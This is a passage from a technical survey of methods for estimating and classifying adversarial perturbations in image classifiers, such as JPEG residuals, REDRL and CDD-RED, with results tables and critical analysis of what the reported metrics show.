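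### What the gap between 99.4% and 85% measures

Replacing the true perturbation with the JPEG residual raises the error rate from 0.6% to about 15%. Nicholson and Emanuele conclude that JPEG gives a good estimate of the perturbation, but they measured how much information the residual carries about the attack class, which can differ widely from its pixel-by-pixel accuracy. For example, an estimator that returns δ with every sign flipped has an error of 2‖δ‖, twice that of an estimator that always returns zero. Yet a network trained on the flipped perturbations would identify attacks as well as one trained on the real ones, whereas a network trained on the zeros could only guess.

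The gap also depends on the network. The JPEG residual is computed from x′ alone, so it cannot contain any information about the attack that x′ lacks. The classifier still did 30 points better with the residual than with the image, because training on the image usually failed to find that information, with results that varied a great deal from run to run. JPEG helps by removing most of the photograph, much as the Laplacian filter did for Goebel and colleagues. For the same reason, 85% is not an upper limit on what an investigator could learn from x′.

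Nicholson and Emanuele present their work as the first direct demonstration that a network can classify perturbations by attack. Souri and colleagues had reported this two years earlier, using a trained reconstruction network instead of JPEG. The newer experiment adds separate classes for different budgets and a baseline that needs little computation, which any trained estimator ought to beat. Nicholson and Emanuele recommend that future work use an estimator that learns from data, and *PRAT* later learned an approximate attack signature from more than 180,000 examples of 13 attacks.

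### An attacker who does not expect the method

All 17 classes are attacks, so the classifier must classify even an unattacked photograph as one of them. Nicholson and Emanuele assume that someone has already noticed the attack, for instance because the model's label is plainly wrong. The classifier would also put an unfamiliar attack in one of the known classes, a problem they leave to later work.

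They also assume that the attacker does not anticipate the method. They did not test attacks designed with JPEG in mind, or attacks modified to make their class hard to recognise. This is some cause for concern, because researchers have already bypassed JPEG as a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes how they wrote a differentiable version of it, through which an attacker can compute gradients. In one of the paper's own tests, a classifier protected by JPEG kept 66% accuracy against a black-box PGD attack and 9% against a white-box one, where the attacker has full access to the model. A perturbation that survives compression is still present in JPEG(x′), so subtracting JPEG(x′) from x′ removes much of it from the estimate. It is an open question whether the attack method could still be identified from what remains.

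A much simpler countermeasure is to save the attacked image as a JPEG. Compressing it again at the same quality changes almost nothing, so the residual is close to zero everywhere. This can happen without the attacker intending it, since many websites compress uploaded images.

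## Residual learning to recognise the attack (Souri et al., 2021)

A network trained on pairs of clean and attacked images can estimate the clean image more flexibly than JPEG compression can. Souri and colleagues made such a network the core of their system for recognising attacks. They first tested how much the true perturbation would help a classifier.

The test used CIFAR-10 images in six classes: clean images, and images attacked by PGD, DeepFool, an adversarial patch, a version of CW that controls the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, or a version that controls its ℓ∞ size. A ResNet18, a small image classifier, classified 57.5% of the images correctly. A second ResNet18, which also received each image's true perturbation, classified 94.2% correctly.

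Part of that gain was easy to achieve, because the perturbation of a clean image is zero everywhere and the second classifier could recognise clean images from the zeros alone. It recognised all of them, while the first classifier recognised only 12%. But the attacks also became easier to tell apart. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 99.9% on DeepFool and from 58.4% to 99.9% on patches.

Each class mixed several settings. PGD, CW ℓ∞ and the patches had budgets of 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, and the largest patch covered a quarter of the image. Souri and colleagues also computed the attacks against four victim models. Their classifier therefore had to identify the algorithm regardless of the attack's strength or victim model. It did not have to estimate the settings, which Goebel and colleagues had tried to do.

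### From the attacked image to its residual

An investigator does not have δ, so Souri and colleagues replaced it with an estimate in their system, REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning). A reconstructor network G estimates the clean image from the attacked one, x̂ = G(x′). Subtracting this estimate from the attacked image gives the residual, δ̂ = x′ − x̂. A recogniser, again a ResNet18, takes the residual and the attacked image together and outputs a probability for each of the six classes.

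Many networks that clean images have a skip connection, a shortcut that adds the input directly to the output, so that the layers in between only have to learn a small correction. Souri and colleagues left skip connections out of REDRL's reconstructor because one would carry the perturbation straight into x̂, and the subtraction would then cancel it. The reconstructor therefore has to rebuild the whole image from its internal features. The perturbation can still travel through the ordinary layers, and only the training discourages that.

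### Four losses

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_attack + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.1 · L_feature + 1.0 · L_label

- L_pixel = ‖x − x̂‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the clean image and the reconstruction. Because the error in the image equals the error in the perturbation, this is also ‖δ̂ − δ‖₁.
- L_feature = ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖₂ compares the two images after a fixed network F, the early part of a VGG16, has turned them into features such as textures and shapes.
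- L_label = −log p, where p is the probability that a fixed image classifier assigns, on seeing x̂, to the label it gave the clean image.
- L_attack = −log q, where q is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the correct attack class.

L_pixel, L_feature and L_label all pull the reconstruction towards the clean image in some respect, but L_attack does not involve the clean image. It falls whenever the residual becomes easier to classify, for whatever reason, and its gradient passes back through the recogniser into the reconstructor.

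The pixel loss strongly constrains the reconstructor to match the clean pixels if it is summed over all pixel values, but hardly does so if it is averaged. The formula reads as a sum, but common software averages by default. Suppose an attack moved every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels and the reconstructor returned the attacked image unchanged. The weighted pixel loss would be 0.96 as a sum and 0.0003 as an average. For comparison, a recogniser that guesses evenly among six classes has a loss of 1.79.

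### Recognition by attack

Souri and colleagues repeated the experiment on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. The table gives the percentage of each class that the recogniser identified from the attacked image alone, with REDRL's estimate added, and with the true perturbation added.

| Class | CIFAR-10: image | + estimate | + true δ | Tiny ImageNet: image | + estimate | + true δ |
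|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| CW ℓ2 | 73.4 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 28.0 | 66.3 | 96.4 |
| CW ℓ∞ | 33.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 | 24.2 | 57.7 | 92.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Overall | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated perturbation was as useful as the true one for recognising the attack. The method also labelled almost no clean CIFAR-10 images as attacked, and only 0.3% of clean Tiny ImageNet images. The comparable figure for Goebel and colleagues was about 6%, although they used different images and attacks.

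On Tiny ImageNet, results with the estimate were 10 points below those with the true perturbation, and almost all of the loss was on the two CW attacks. The loss must come from the reconstruction, because the attacks were no harder to tell apart than on CIFAR-10, where true perturbations gave slightly worse results. Souri and colleagues point out that Tiny ImageNet is more varied, which makes clean images harder to model, and that its image classifiers label only about 65% of clean images correctly, which makes L_label a poorer guide. Neither point explains why DeepFool reached only 64.0% with the true perturbation, because that test used neither the reconstructor nor L_label.

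Souri and colleagues then retrained the system without some of the losses. The figures are percentages rounded to whole numbers, and the last four columns are for Tiny ImageNet.

| Losses used | CIFAR-10 overall | Tiny overall | DeepFool | CW ℓ2 | CW ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, pixel | 91 | 82 | 87 | 59 | 43 |
| Attack, pixel, feature | 93 | 83 | 94 | 60 | 43 |
| Attack, pixel, label | 94 | 84 | 72 | 62 | 54 |
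| All four | 94 | 86 | 75 | 66 | 58 |
| None (true δ supplied) | 94 | 96 | 64 | 96 | 93 |

The pixel and attack losses alone give most of the improvement over the bare image, and the feature and label losses together add under 4 points overall on either dataset. Every version includes L_attack, so the experiment does not show how recognisable the residuals would be if the reconstructor were trained only to restore images. No version omits the subtraction, so some of the gain may come from putting a second, larger network in front of the recogniser.

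### Do the reconstructions get their labels back?

A good reconstruction should also restore the clean image's label. The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet50 labelled correctly before and after reconstruction.

| Class | CIFAR-10: before | After | Tiny ImageNet: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.0 | 94.0 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| PGD | 2.1 | 90.9 | 0.3 | 37.8 |
| DeepFool | 7.4 | 87.6 | 11.5 | 51.3 |
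| CW ℓ2 | 0.1 | 88.2 | 0.1 | 39.5 |
| CW ℓ∞ | 13.5 | 85.0 | 2.7 | 40.9 |
| Patch | 79.0 | 93.3 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

On CIFAR-10, reconstruction restores most of the lost accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it raises accuracy on PGD images to only 37.8%, little more than half the accuracy on clean images, and to 26.1% with a VGG19. Yet the recogniser identified 99.9% of those PGD images. It identified fewer of the DeepFool images, but more of them were classified correctly after reconstruction. Either the reconstructions of PGD images still contain an effective part of the attack, or they have lost details that the classifier needs. In both cases, the residual differs from δ in ways that affect the victim classifier but don't prevent the recogniser from identifying the attack.

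Even the restored labels are not independent evidence of a good reconstruction, because L_label trains the reconstructor to produce them. A network trained this way can learn to add a small perturbation of its own that pushes the image back towards the correct label. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than a tenth of a point on any of the four classifiers on either dataset. That is a surprisingly small change for a network that rebuilds every image without a shortcut, and L_label is probably part of the reason. Gong and colleagues, whose method is covered in the next section, also use labels in training, but they measure the error in the pixels as well.

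### Estimates that beat the true perturbation

The recogniser was more accurate with the estimated perturbation than with the true one in three cases. On CIFAR-10, it identified 74.1% of CW ℓ∞ attacks with the estimate and 71.6% with the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, it identified 75.3% of DeepFool attacks with the estimate and 64.0% with the true perturbation, and it gained 0.2 points on PGD attacks.

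Like a JPEG residual, the estimate contains no information about the attack that x′ lacks, whereas the true δ, combined with x′, reveals the clean image. The estimate therefore cannot have outperformed δ by containing more information, and an ideal recogniser would do at least as well with δ in every overall comparison. A real recogniser can still do better with the estimate if it presents the evidence in a form that is easier to use.

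REDRL's training encourages this. The reconstructor is itself a deep network, and L_attack rewards it for detecting the type of attack and adjusting x̂ so that the type is easier to identify from the residual. If it detects signs of DeepFool, for instance, it could add a faint pattern to x̂ that it adds for no other attack. The pattern would then be part of δ̂ although it was never part of δ.

Such a pattern adds very little to the other losses. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level adds at most 0.12 to the weighted pixel loss if it is a sum, and 0.00004 if it is an average. A recogniser that assigns probability 0.5 to each of two attacks has a loss of 0.69, most of which would disappear if the pattern let it identify the attack. L_feature and L_label limit which patterns add so little loss, but a one-level change does not usually alter a classifier's label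 unless someone has designed it to.

Similar codes have emerged in other systems that train two networks together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) examines a method for explaining image classifications in which one network selects the important pixels and another predicts the label from the selection. When the first network could select only one pixel per image, the pair still classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. A single pixel's brightness cannot identify the digit. The first network had classified the image itself and encoded the label in the position of the pixel it selected. Jethani and colleagues also proved that, if the input determines the label and there are no more classes than input values, the best solution under the method's objective never needs to select more than one value. REDRL has six classes and thousands of values in which to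 encode them, although the theorem does not account for its pixel loss.

The code can be invisible to a person looking at the image. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that convert images from one style to another and back. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on aerial photographs and maps. The networks reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map on which the roof was plain grey. The first network had added the information to the map as a faint high-frequency signal. Random noise of about three brightness levels ruined the recovered photograph, as did JPEG compression. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the trick as a loophole, because the networks met their training objective without learning the intended translation. The signal is weaker than the perturbations REDRL has to estimate.

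No experiment in the 2021 paper shows that REDRL does this, and the two surprising figures may have a more ordinary explanation. Each figure is the share of one class that the recogniser found, and a recogniser can find more DeepFool attacks by labelling more inputs as DeepFool. The CW results fit this explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, switching from the true perturbation to the estimate raised the share found by 11 points for DeepFool but lowered it by 30 for CW ℓ2 and 35 for CW ℓ∞. The version without L_label found 94% of DeepFool attacks but 43% of CW ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 2.5 points on CW ℓ∞ came with losses of 2.0 on CW ℓ2 and 2.5 on DeepFool.

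Class sizes may also have contributed. The overall accuracy of 95.7% is possible only if DeepFool made up less than 12% of the Tiny ImageNet test images. A recogniser that cannot distinguish DeepFool from a more common attack makes fewer errors by predicting the common one, which would lower the 64.0% accuracy on DeepFool. The gain of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be chance, and Souri and colleagues do not report how much results varied across training runs.

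The two figures therefore do not prove that class information leaks into the residual. Even so, high recognition accuracy is weak evidence of faithful recovery, because L_attack also lets the system reach it with a residual that is partly perturbation and partly label information. The overall tie on CIFAR-10 calls for the same caution, because a faithful estimate would ordinarily lose some accuracy relative to the true perturbation.

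The attacks leave recognisable signatures even without such help. JPEG residuals involve no training and still identify attacks well. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a network that learned to extract perturbations before a classifier was trained on its output, so the attack classes could not influence the extraction. The classifier could still tell PGD, CW and DeepFool apart, including when the attacks targeted victim models it had not trained on.

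The most direct way to check REDRL would be to compare ‖δ̂ − δ‖ with ‖δ‖. Souri and colleagues had every clean image, and L_pixel is already the ℓ1 version of this error, but they do not report it in their paper. Their poster at the 2024 ICASSP signal-processing conference lists only attack-recognition results. In the abstract of the published version, they say they show how to reconstruct a perturbation, again without an error figure.

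Another check would be to test REDRL's residuals on a recogniser trained only on true perturbations. This follows the remedy Jethani and colleagues propose for their own problem, which is to judge the output with a network that was not trained alongside the one that produced it. Such a recogniser would not have learned any private code, so if it did much worse on the residuals than REDRL's own recogniser does, the residuals must differ systematically from real perturbations.

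### Which layers each attack affects

Souri and colleagues also looked for attack signatures inside the victim model. This analysis uses the attacked images directly, without a reconstructor, so leakage cannot affect it.

The method comes from Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, who wanted to find the parts of a network responsible for a mistake. An image network consists largely of filters, small sets of weights that respond to particular patterns. For each filter k, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's weights and averages the magnitudes to get gₖ. Filters in early layers have large gradients on almost every image, so the method then compares gₖ with its mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ over a validation set. In the version that Souri and colleagues use, the saliency of the filter is

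ŝₖ = |gₖ − μₖ| / σₖ

If a filter normally has a value of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and an attacked image produces 0.035, its saliency is 3.

To test whether salient filters cause mistakes, Levin and colleagues switched them off in a ResNet50, using ordinary photographs that it had misclassified. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered its confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off around 30 salient filters corrected 12% of the mistakes.

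Souri and colleagues averaged the saliency profiles over the test set. For the attacks, they kept only images that the victim had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. PGD, CW ℓ2 and the patch mostly affected the final layers, and their profiles had similar shapes but different heights. DeepFool mostly affected the earlier layers, and CW ℓ∞ affected nearly all of them. These patterns were broadly the same in all four victim models, with some differences between the two datasets.

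However, concentration in the final layers is a weak signature of an attack. Levin and colleagues found that deeper layers are also the most salient for misclassified photographs that have not been attacked, while earlier layers are often the most salient for correctly classified ones. DeepFool's examples are only just misclassified, which may be why their profile resembles that of correctly classified images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CW ℓ2, with the settings used here, is also meant to stop close to the boundary but mostly affects the final layers.

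The absolute value in the formula also makes saliency ambiguous, because unusually large and unusually small gradients can get the same score. Levin and colleagues keep the sign, so a filter with an unusually small gradient gets a negative score. Souri and colleagues' version gives the filter in the example above a saliency of 3 whether its gradient measure is 0.035 or 0.005. They write that DeepFool "focuses on the earlier layers", but the profile shows that those layers behaved unusually, not that they were more involved in the mistake.

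More recent measurements support the idea that attacks disturb some layers much more than others. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares images before and after an attack or a harmless change, such as cropping, across 12 combinations of dataset and model. At least one layer moved outside its normal range for 88% of attacked images, against 4% of harmlessly altered ones. The most affected layer accounted for 70% of the total disturbance on average. Some CW examples stayed within the normal range at every layer. These averages pool several attacks, so they do not show that each attack affects a different layer most.

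A saliency profile would also be hard to use on a single suspicious image. Computing the profile requires the victim model and, for the loss, the image's correct label. Souri and colleagues plotted differences between averages over many images, and they did not test whether the profile of one image is enough to identify the attack.

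## Denoising that preserves the classifier's predictions (Gong et al., 2022)

Gong and colleagues built a system similar to Souri and colleagues' at about the same time. They measured how far their estimated perturbations were from the true ones, which Souri and colleagues did not report for their own residuals. They also tested whether the estimated perturbation affects the victim model in the same way as the real one. An estimate can do well on one test and badly on the other.

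Gong et al. (2022) train a denoiser D on pairs of attacked and clean images. Its output, x̂ = D(x′), is the estimate of the clean image, and the residual x′ − x̂ is the estimated perturbation δ̂.

To see what δ̂ does, Gong and colleagues add it to the true clean image:

x′_RED = x + δ̂

Adding a perfect estimate of the perturbation to the clean image x reproduces the adversarial example. Computing x′_RED requires x, so it is possible in experiments that kept the clean images but not for an investigator who has only the suspicious image.

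If e is the error x̂ − x, these definitions give x̂ = x + e and x′_RED = x′ − e, so both reconstructions contain the same error with opposite signs.

### Pixels, labels and heat maps

Gong and colleagues score an estimate in three ways. One is the pixel error, the average ℓ2 length of e, which is also the error in the estimated perturbation.

Prediction alignment compares labels. Clean alignment is the share of test images for which the victim gives x̂ the same label as x. Adversarial alignment is the share for which it gives x′_RED the same label as x′, so δ̂ has to cause the same mistake as δ. If every attack in the test set succeeded, always estimating δ̂ = 0 would score 0% on both, because x̂ would equal x′ and x′_RED would equal x.

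Attribution alignment compares heat maps from GradCAM, a visualisation method that uses gradients to mark the parts of an image that raise the score of a given class. In one example, an attack that hardly changes the pixels of a photograph changes its label from "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, to "shower curtain", and the marked regions change too. Gong and colleagues draw maps of x̂ and x′_RED for both labels and compare them with the maps of x and x′. They score each comparison by dividing the area that the two marked regions share by the total area they cover together.

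A forensic investigator could use the heat maps to see which part of the picture the attack relied on. But the maps are coarse, often computed on a grid of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, and they show how the victim model responds rather than what the attacker added. Two perturbations that differ in most pixels can produce similar maps.

### Why a small pixel error is not enough

Gong and colleagues' denoising-only baseline trains the denoiser to minimise the average absolute difference between x̂ and x. On their ImageNet test set, it restored the clean label for only 42.80% of images.

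Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) had already run into this problem in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained two denoisers, an autoencoder and a U-Net, on pixel error alone. The autoencoder squeezes the image through a narrow bottleneck and loses fine detail, while the U-Net has side connections that carry the detail past the bottleneck. The table shows results for attacks computed with access to the classifier, at two ℓ∞ budgets given in brightness levels.

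| | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Accuracy | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error at the larger perturbation budget, but the classifier was slightly less accurate than with no denoising. The autoencoder doubled the pixel error at the smaller budget, but more than tripled the classifier's accuracy.

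The linear model from the start of the report, in which many small changes all push the score the same way, explains how this can happen. If a denoiser shrinks every change by 60%, the remaining 40% still push in the same direction, enough to keep the wrong label if the attack had some margin. The effects of a random error of the same size would mostly cancel out. Liao and colleagues followed the leftover perturbation through the network on 30 images and saw the disturbance grow from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to that of the original attack and much larger than that of random noise.

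To remedy this, Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser to match the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 75.2% at the smaller budget and 69.2% at the larger one, against 76.7% for clean images without a denoiser. But the denoised images were now further from the clean ones than the attacked images were. Liao and colleagues plotted the estimated change at each pixel against the true change and fitted a line. For the pixel-trained denoiser, the slope was below 1, so it removed only part of the attack. For the output-trained denoiser, the slope was above 1, with wide scatter. They concluded that this denoiser removes some of the attack and also adds a helpful perturbation, which makes it a good defence but a poor way to estimate δ.

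### Building CDD-RED

Gong and colleagues' method, class-discriminative denoising for RED (CDD-RED), keeps the pixel loss and adds two terms that depend on labels:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ · [CE(f̂(x̂), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x′_RED), f̂(x′))]

Here f̂ is a fixed classifier, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the classifier's probabilities for the reconstruction match those for the original. Gong and colleagues used VGG19 as f̂ throughout, even for attacks on other networks, so the defender can train the denoiser without the victim model.

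The first cross-entropy term rewards the denoiser for restoring the clean label, like a similar term in REDRL. The second is new and penalises side effects of denoising that the first misses. For example, if the denoiser smooths a photograph of a bird but leaves it recognisable, the label of x̂ is correct, but the missing feather texture becomes part of δ̂. Adding δ̂ to the clean image doubles that texture, which may change the label of x′_RED to one other than the attacker's.

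Both terms penalise an estimate δ̂ that is too weak, because it leaves part of the attack in x̂ and may not change the clean image's label when added to it. Neither term does much to prevent an estimate that is too strong, because exaggerating the attack puts x̂ well on the correct side of the class boundary and x′_RED well on the wrong side. Only the pixel loss clearly discourages this.

Gong and colleagues also vary the training images. They apply the same transformation t to both images in a pair, so that the difference between the two is still the perturbation, moved or cut in the same way:

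t(x′) − t(x) = t(δ)

Gong and colleagues tried rotation, translation, cropping with padding, blanking out a rectangle, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Cropping and CutMix each improved both pixel error and alignment, and combining them did better still. They left out blurring and recolouring, which would make the original pair harder to reconstruct.

A transformation can also spoil the label terms. Cropping may cut off the bird, or it may break the attack so that x′ gets its correct label back. In the second case, the adversarial term would reward a δ̂ that has no effect. CDD-RED therefore uses a transformed pair in the label terms only if f̂ gives both images the same labels as before:

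F̂(t(x)) = F̂(x) and F̂(t(x′)) = F̂(x′)

where F̂ is the top label from f̂. The pixel loss uses every transformed pair. When Gong and colleagues removed this filter, the pixel error rose from 13.04 to 15.52 and adversarial alignment fell from 80.43% to 75.92%. Using only untransformed images in the label terms did less damage, with an error of 13.50 and an adversarial alignment of 79.99%.

### Results on ImageNet

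Gong and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, PGD and CW, using five victim models (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 and InceptionV3). They collected 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations of attack and model, for a total of 37,500 training images and 7,500 validation images. The test set had another 28,000 images. The perturbation budgets ranged from 1 to 20 brightness levels for FGSM and from 1 to 40 for PGD, well above the usual maximum of 16.

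Gong et al. compared CDD-RED with denoising-only and with denoised smoothing, a defence that places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The training loss for denoised smoothing covers pixel error and the clean label but not the adversarial label. All three methods used the same denoising network.

| | Denoising-only | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
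| Clean alignment | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| Adversarial alignment | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |
| Distance between victim's scores for x and x̂ | 47.81 | 37.21 | 37.07 |
| Distance between victim's scores for x′ and x′_RED | 115.09 | 150.02 | 78.21 |

CDD-RED restores about as many clean labels as denoised smoothing with a third less pixel error, and its perturbations reproduce the attacker's label more often. The last row supports the argument for the second label term, because denoised smoothing has the worst result there even though its clean reconstructions are nearly as good as CDD-RED's by the victim's scores.

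Compared with denoising-only, CDD-RED doubles clean alignment at the cost of a 40% larger pixel error. The weight λ controls this trade-off.

| λ | Pixel error | Clean alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% | 73.37% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% | 78.25% |
| 0.025 (default) | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% | 79.94% |

With λ = 0, the method differs from denoising-only just in its transformations, which improve all three measures a little. The label terms add the other 38 points of clean alignment but also account for all of the increase in pixel error. Raising λ above its default increases the error further without improving alignment. λ = 0 is the best setting in the table for estimating the pixel changes accurately.

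With ResNet50 as the guiding classifier, the results were almost the same as with VGG19, but a ResNet50 trained to resist attacks gave a lower pixel error, 10.09, and clean alignment of only 57.88%. Gong and colleagues attribute the low alignment to robust models' lower accuracy on ordinary images. Another possible reason is that a robust classifier's output hardly changes in response to leftover perturbations, so it gives the denoiser little guidance on removing them.

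The main results do not include the error from leaving each image unchanged, which would equal the average length of the perturbations. An appendix gives this figure as 20.60 for one set of PGD examples, on which CDD-RED's error was 11.73, or 57% as large. The ratio is probably worse for CW attacks, whose perturbations are usually much smaller.

Gong and colleagues use heat maps to show the distribution of overlap scores for each method. CDD-RED's scores cluster more towards the high end than those of the two baselines.

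### Restored labels with a large pixel error

Gong and colleagues also ran the ImageNet-trained denoisers on CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD with ε = 8/255. Here the known budget gives an upper limit on the size of the perturbation. None of an image's 3,072 values can change by more than 8/255, so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

| | Pixel error | As a share of 1.74 | Clean alignment | Adversarial alignment |
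|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising-only | 0.94 | 54% | 9.90% | 92.55% |
| Denoised smoothing | 4.50 | 259% | 71.75% | 89.70% |
| CDD-RED | 1.52 | 87% | 71.80% | 99.55% |

CDD-RED's error is nearly as large as the largest possible perturbation. The true perturbations must be somewhat smaller than that, because PGD doesn't change every pixel by the full budget. If the root-mean-square change was 7 levels instead of 8, the average perturbation had a length of 1.52, and an estimate of zero would have been as accurate as CDD-RED's. Denoised smoothing's error was at least two and a half times as large as the error from estimating zero. Yet CDD-RED and denoised smoothing each restored the label of more than 70% of the images, while denoising-only, which had by far the smallest error, restored fewer than 10%.

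A small example shows the same pattern. It uses the earlier three-pixel perturbation, δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and a linear victim model whose loss has gradient (6, −3, 2), so the attack raises the loss by 0.33. There are two classes, and the predicted label changes once the loss has risen by 0.10.

| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| δ̂ | (0.015, −0.015, 0.015) | (0.07, −0.03, 0.03) |
| Left in the image, δ − δ̂ | (0.015, −0.015, 0.015) | (−0.04, 0, 0) |
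| Length of the error | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Effect of the remainder on the loss | +0.165 | −0.24 |
| Clean label restored? | No | Yes |
| Effect of δ̂ on the loss | +0.165 | +0.57 |
| Attacker's label reproduced? | Yes | Yes |

Estimate A is exactly half of the true perturbation, so subtracting it leaves the other half in the image, which is enough to keep the wrong label. Estimate B is exactly right for two pixels, but its value for the most influential pixel is more than double the true change. B's error is larger than A's, but it helps the classifier predict the correct label.

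Denoising-only behaved like estimate A on CIFAR-10. The part of the attack it extracted caused the same misclassification as the full attack in 92.55% of cases, and the part it left behind prevented recovery of the clean label in 90.10%. The attack was evidently much stronger than necessary, so either part alone could fool the victim classifier. High adversarial alignment is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate when the attack is strong.

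CDD-RED's estimates do contain pixel-level information about δ. If an error is 87% as long as δ, the cosine similarity between δ̂ and δ must be at least 0.49, whereas two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. This guarantee disappears if the error is at least as long as δ. By the same calculation, an error of 54% guarantees a similarity of at least 0.84. On this dataset, denoising-only therefore estimates the changes to the pixels more accurately, while CDD-RED better captures the attack's effect on the victim model.

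*Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a monograph from the same research group, describes perturbation estimation as closely related to purification, which cleans images so that attacks have less effect on a model's predictions. The two tasks overlap, but the goal of purification gives no reason to prefer estimate A to estimate B.

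It is unclear how much the CIFAR-10 result depends on the change of dataset. A denoiser trained on 32 × 32 images would probably have made smaller pixel errors. But in every other comparison of the three methods that Gong and colleagues report, denoising-only also had the smallest pixel errors and denoised smoothing the largest.

### Attacking the image back to its true class

Running a second attack on an adversarial example can restore the correct label without a trained denoiser. Gong and colleagues tested this on PGD examples in a best case for the defender, who knows the true class, the victim model and the attack budget. The defender runs PGD on x′ with the true class as the target, treats the result as x̂, and subtracts it from x′ to estimate the perturbation.

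| | Pixel error | Clean alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD back, 10 steps, ε = 10/255 | 22.67 | 82.60% | 7.20% |
| PGD back, 10 steps, ε = 20/255 | 27.63 | 96.20% | 6.20% |
| PGD back, 20 steps, ε = 20/255 | 27.53 | 99.80% | 4.80% |
| CDD-RED | 11.73 | 83.20% | 97.40% |

The strongest version restored almost every label. But all three errors exceed 20.60, the error from estimating the perturbation as zero, so the second attack moved the image further from the clean one. The low adversarial alignment confirms that the second attack did not undo the first. If it had, reversing its perturbation and adding the result to the clean image would have reproduced the attacker's label. This happened in fewer than one case in ten.

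An input can cross a class boundary in many directions, and the second attack follows the gradient at x′. In a space with over a hundred thousand dimensions, that direction can be almost at right angles to the original perturbation, in which case the second perturbation moves the input farther from the clean image.

In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) recover the original label by attacking x′ again, but only until its label changes, and taking the new label as the original one. The method doesn't require knowing the true class. For untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, the recovered label was correct more than 90% of the time across seven attack methods and three image datasets.

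Gong et al. also measured how closely the reverse of the second perturbation matched the first. On CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the second attack, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.978 for CW to 0.008 for LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels by large amounts. After the second attack, the label was still correct for 91.3% of the LocalSearch examples. The LocalSearch perturbations had an average length of 5.756, and the second attack moved the images by only 0.019.

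The CW result complicates Gong and colleagues' conclusion. With a similarity of 0.978, the second attack points almost exactly back along the first, and a defender who also knew the length of δ could rescale it to estimate δ with an error of about 21%. The close alignment makes sense because CW looks for a short route across the boundary and DeepFool looks for a short route back. However, the second attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, after about 1/500 of the distance to the clean image, so the defender can't tell from it how much further to go.

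Labels are also harder to recover when the attacker targets a specific wrong class. Morimoto and colleagues recovered only 12% to 17% of the labels of FGSM examples when the target was the class the victim model had ranked fifth, although they did much better against iterative attacks.

Some labels can even be recovered without looking at the image. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, counted how often an attack turns each original class into each wrong one. Given only the wrong label, they correctly guessed the original label for 40.15% of FGSM examples on MNIST, where chance is 11%. The method failed when the attacker picked the wrong class at random. A restored label can therefore come from regularities in the victim model's mistakes, without involving δ.

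### Attacks outside the training set

Gong and colleagues tested CDD-RED on several attacks not used in its training. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks. Feature Attack makes the victim's internal response to one image resemble its response to another. Wasserstein attacks move brightness between pixels, with a limit on the amount moved times the distance. In the last row of the table, the attacker has a copy of the denoiser and looks for perturbations that still work after denoising.

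| Attack | CDD-RED pixel error | Clean alignment: denoising-only | CDD-RED | Adversarial alignment: denoising-only | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
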